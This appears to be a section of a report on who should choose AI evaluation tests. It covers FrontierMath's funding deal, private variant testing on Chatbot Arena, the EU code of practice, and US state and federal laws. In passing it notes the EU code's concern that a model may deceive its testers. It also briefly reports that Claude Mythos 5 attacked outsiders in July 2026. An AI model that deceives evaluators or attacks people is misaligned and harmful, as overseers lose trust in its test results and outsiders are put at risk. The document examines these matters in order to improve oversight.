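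Epoch AI then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

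In the comments on the LessWrong post, an Epoch AI employee apologised and said the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to name its funder. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's result was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far when they argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch AI could use the 50 withheld solutions to check. Writing hundreds of research-level problems is also expensive, and Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI.

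But a promise not to train on a test doesn't remove the advantage of having it. Several commenters pointed out that OpenAI could run experimental versions of a model on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score. This kind of selection can change a model's results considerably, as Yang and colleagues found for worst-group accuracy. OpenAI's competitors could not do this because they did not have the FrontierMath problems.

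The disclosure has since become routine. Our World in Data (2026) says that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and that OpenAI's models are among those it tests. Only 12 of the problems are public. The main risk of such a contract for a mathematics test is an inflated score. If a developer owned a test for dangerous biological knowledge on the same terms, it could adjust its safeguards until they passed those particular questions.

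### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into a ranking that companies cite when they launch models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

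"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, reports that some companies could test many versions of a model privately on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions there in a single month before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would, on average, have been about two standard errors above the true value by chance.

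Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models shared less than a third. To test whether such data helps, they trained a model on varying amounts of it. With the largest amount, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts resembling those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. The organisers said their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. They estimated picking the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points to a score after 3,000 votes, and that new votes would gradually remove the advantage. They also objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment can't show for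 certain how people would vote.

The organisers are right that a lucky score should fall as more people vote. But a company that tests 27 versions can also find the one that the site's voters like most, and new votes don't remove that advantage. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models. That is true only if the version voters prefer is also the best for other purposes.

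Llama 4 shows how the two can differ. Willison (2025) quotes the organisers as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly available version separately. Meta had thus built a version to suit the test, which is more direct evidence of a test's influence than most of the rankings discussed earlier.

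The organisers promised to label scores as provisional when a company had tested more than ten versions at once, and to mark retired models clearly. They did not plan to publish every private score or limit the number of private versions, which were two of the paper's main recommendations. Willison had criticised their first response for avoiding the point about unpublished scores.

Arena has since become a large business. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue from selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies reached $100 million in June 2026. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. Arena now has a financial reason to avoid rules that its largest customers dislike, which it did not have as a university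 project, though this doesn't show that it favours them.

### What do the laws require?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on test conditions. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI has signed the safety chapter. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

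The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Developers must test a model with the kinds of tools and software people are expected to use with it, including those already used with similar models. Their testing must also match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model and reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers. Developers can show that results carry over to real use by documenting how varied their test environment is and how it differs from the real world.

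The chapter also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a developer can't rely entirely on a fixed list of questions. It names four dangers that developers must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other dangers. The chapter includes "lack of performance reliability" among the possible causes, although agent benchmarks have largely neglected it.

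In most cases, outside evaluators must test the model as well. They must be financially independent of the developer, and they should get enough time and access to versions with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days. But if a developer searches early and finds no one qualified, it can continue without them, as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The developer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

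California's SB 53 is mainly about disclosure and doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. According to the California Legislature's analysis, developers with revenues above $500 million must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that, before deploying a frontier model, developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say what part any outside evaluators played.

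According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would also have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The audits would have checked only whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so a developer with an easy test could have passed by running it as promised.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply with SB 53 by announcing that it does almost nothing about these risks. The advocacy group preferred New York's RAISE Act, which required reasonable safety protocols in the version the legislature passed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

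Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits' effect on test conditions will depend on whether auditors may question a developer's choice of tests or only check that the developer ran them.

Three federal proposals would give the government a larger role. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

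| Law or proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main provision on testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | voluntary, in use | tests must reflect expected use, usually with outside evaluators |
| California SB 53 | in force | developers summarise their own risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | developers publish their safety frameworks |
| Illinois SB 315 | takes effect at the start of 2027 | yearly independent audits from 2028 |
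| FRONTIER Act | proposed | federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | proposed | government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | government evaluators inside AI companies |

None of the laws already passed prescribes a particular test, and for good reason. A statute that listed prompts for language models would be out of date within months, and developers could train on them, just as carmakers could design their engines around Europe's predictable old emissions test. But a law can still say who chooses the questions. Under the EU code, the developer chooses them, together with any outside evaluators. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would need some way to decide which tests a model had to pass before approval.

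### Five possible choosers

The table compares five candidates on what they know, how independent they are of the developer, what access they have, how quickly they can act and how legitimate their choices would be. The entries are judgments based on the cases described so far.

| Chooser | Knowledge | Independence | Access | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | best on the model and its users | very low | complete | fast | low |
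| Independent evaluator | strong on particular dangers | depends on who pays | what the developer allows | fairly fast | moderate |
| Regulator | depends on its staff | high, if it avoids industry influence | can be compulsory | slow | high |
| Insurer | good where many claims exist | fairly high | can be a condition of cover | slow at first | moderate |
| Affected public | best on local conditions | high | usually only released products | quick to report, slow to consult | high |

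Developers have information that nobody else can get, such as the recent conversations behind OpenAI's forecasts. They can also try new kinds of tests on their own models, as Anthropic did with its computer-screen tasks. If an outsider chose every test, problems visible only from inside the company might take longer to find. But Uber also had the best information about its cars and still did not design its software to expect people to cross the street outside crosswalks.

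Independent evaluators can look for problems that a developer would rather not find. The American Automobile Association's night tests exposed a weakness in pedestrian braking years before the main safety ratings covered it. But the AAA could test any car on the market, while an AI evaluator needs permission to test an unreleased model and may lose that permission after an unwelcome report. The EU code partly addresses this problem by barring developers from retaliating against evaluators who follow certain rules, and from delaying publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These protections cover tests of models already on the market.

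A regulator can demand access and stop a release, and voters can hold the government that appoints it to account. Its main weaknesses are slowness and limited expertise. Europe's road test for diesel emissions took about six years to introduce. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and change its hiring rules, because too few specialists were willing to work in government. They cited AISI, which pays unusually well for a government body and recruits directly from AI companies, as proof that governments can attract these specialists.

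Insurers have already improved car safety by changing crash tests through IIHS, with crash statistics to help them decide what to test. They also lose money when a product causes harm, so they have a reason to find out where it fails. This works well for harms common enough to produce many claims. But if a catastrophe has never happened, an insurer has no claims to learn from, and the losses could exceed what it could pay. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of human control over AI systems, might not lead to a claim at all.

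People affected by AI know about conditions that specialists overlook. Branford and Kraft argue that the present system sidelines smaller laboratories and marginalised groups of users, even when nobody intends it. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places, so a model could do well on them and still serve much of the world badly.

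Chatbot Arena shows that the public can take part in testing on a large scale. Its users choose their own prompts and have submitted more than ten million votes. But these volunteers compare two answers in a few moments, and they may prefer a confident or flattering answer to a correct one. They also can't tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and it would be unsafe to have thousands of them try to find out. The public is therefore better placed to say which conditions and harms matter than to run every test.

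### Dividing the work

No single party has both a developer's knowledge and an outsider's independence, so it makes sense to divide the choice. The developer could first state the conditions in which it expects people to use the model. An outsider would then choose hidden tests, some within those conditions and some beyond them. After release, incidents would lead to new tests.

The outsider wouldn't have to test everything. Suppose that there are 20 hard conditions, and a model would fail in exactly one of them. Failing a test would delay its release at a cost of $10 million. If the developer picks four conditions to test, it can leave out the bad one and save nothing by fixing the problem. If an outsider picks four at random and keeps the choice secret, the expected cost of leaving the problem alone is

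(4 / 20) × $10 million = $2 million

The developer now has a reason to spend up to $2 million on a condition that will probably not be in the test. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that somebody has listed all 20 conditions and that failing the test carries a real penalty. If failure doesn't affect sales or release, keeping the test secret won't change the developer's decision.

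Tests need to go beyond the conditions a developer states, because otherwise the developer could make its test easier by stating very few. EU approval rules for self-driving cars already address this for weather by requiring a car to stop safely when it reaches its limits. Such limits are harder to set for a general-purpose model. A company may say that its chatbot isn't for medical advice, but people will ask it about their symptoms anyway. An outsider could compare the stated uses with records of real conversations, add any common use the company left out, and test whether the model recognises requests it can't handle safely.

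Parts of this arrangement already exist. The EU code requires developers to report how they assume people will use a model, and the conditions in which their case for its safety would no longer hold. MLCommons and NIST run tests on hidden data. On a smaller scale, Epoch AI withholds the solutions to 50 problems, although OpenAI owns those problems too.

An incident can lead to a new test. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in July 2026, AISI's investigators turned that behaviour into a cyber test for other models. The EU code encourages something similar by requiring developers to investigate the causes of serious incidents, report any related near misses they find, and consider incidents when deciding whether to assess a model more thoroughly. Near misses are particularly useful for designing tests because they can reveal a condition missing from existing tests before anyone gets hurt.

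National institutes can add test conditions that companies and researchers in a few countries neglect. In 2025, institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's, tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. Speakers of these languages helped translate the prompts and judge the answers. The exercise mostly tested chat, so it only partly fills the gap that agent benchmarks leave. An institute that knows a language well can also write prompts about local laws, insults and scams, which prompts translated from English would miss.

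Members of the public could contribute in the same way. Yu and colleagues propose permanent portals where outsiders could submit newly discovered failures. The benchmark's maintainers would check each one, credit the person who found it and add it to a numbered new version, so that old and new scores remain comparable. The EU code lists community consultations and lay interviews among the methods that developers may use, but doesn't require them.

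Someone still has to decide what happens when the developer and the outsider disagree. Under the EU code, the developer makes the first decision and the AI Office can challenge it. In most of the United States, an outside evaluator who finds a serious failure can do little more than publish it. Publishing was enough for IIHS, because buyers noticed its ratings and carmakers wanted its awards. It might also be enough for a chatbot's ordinary failures, but when a danger could kill many people before customers could react, somebody other than the developer needs the power to delay the release.
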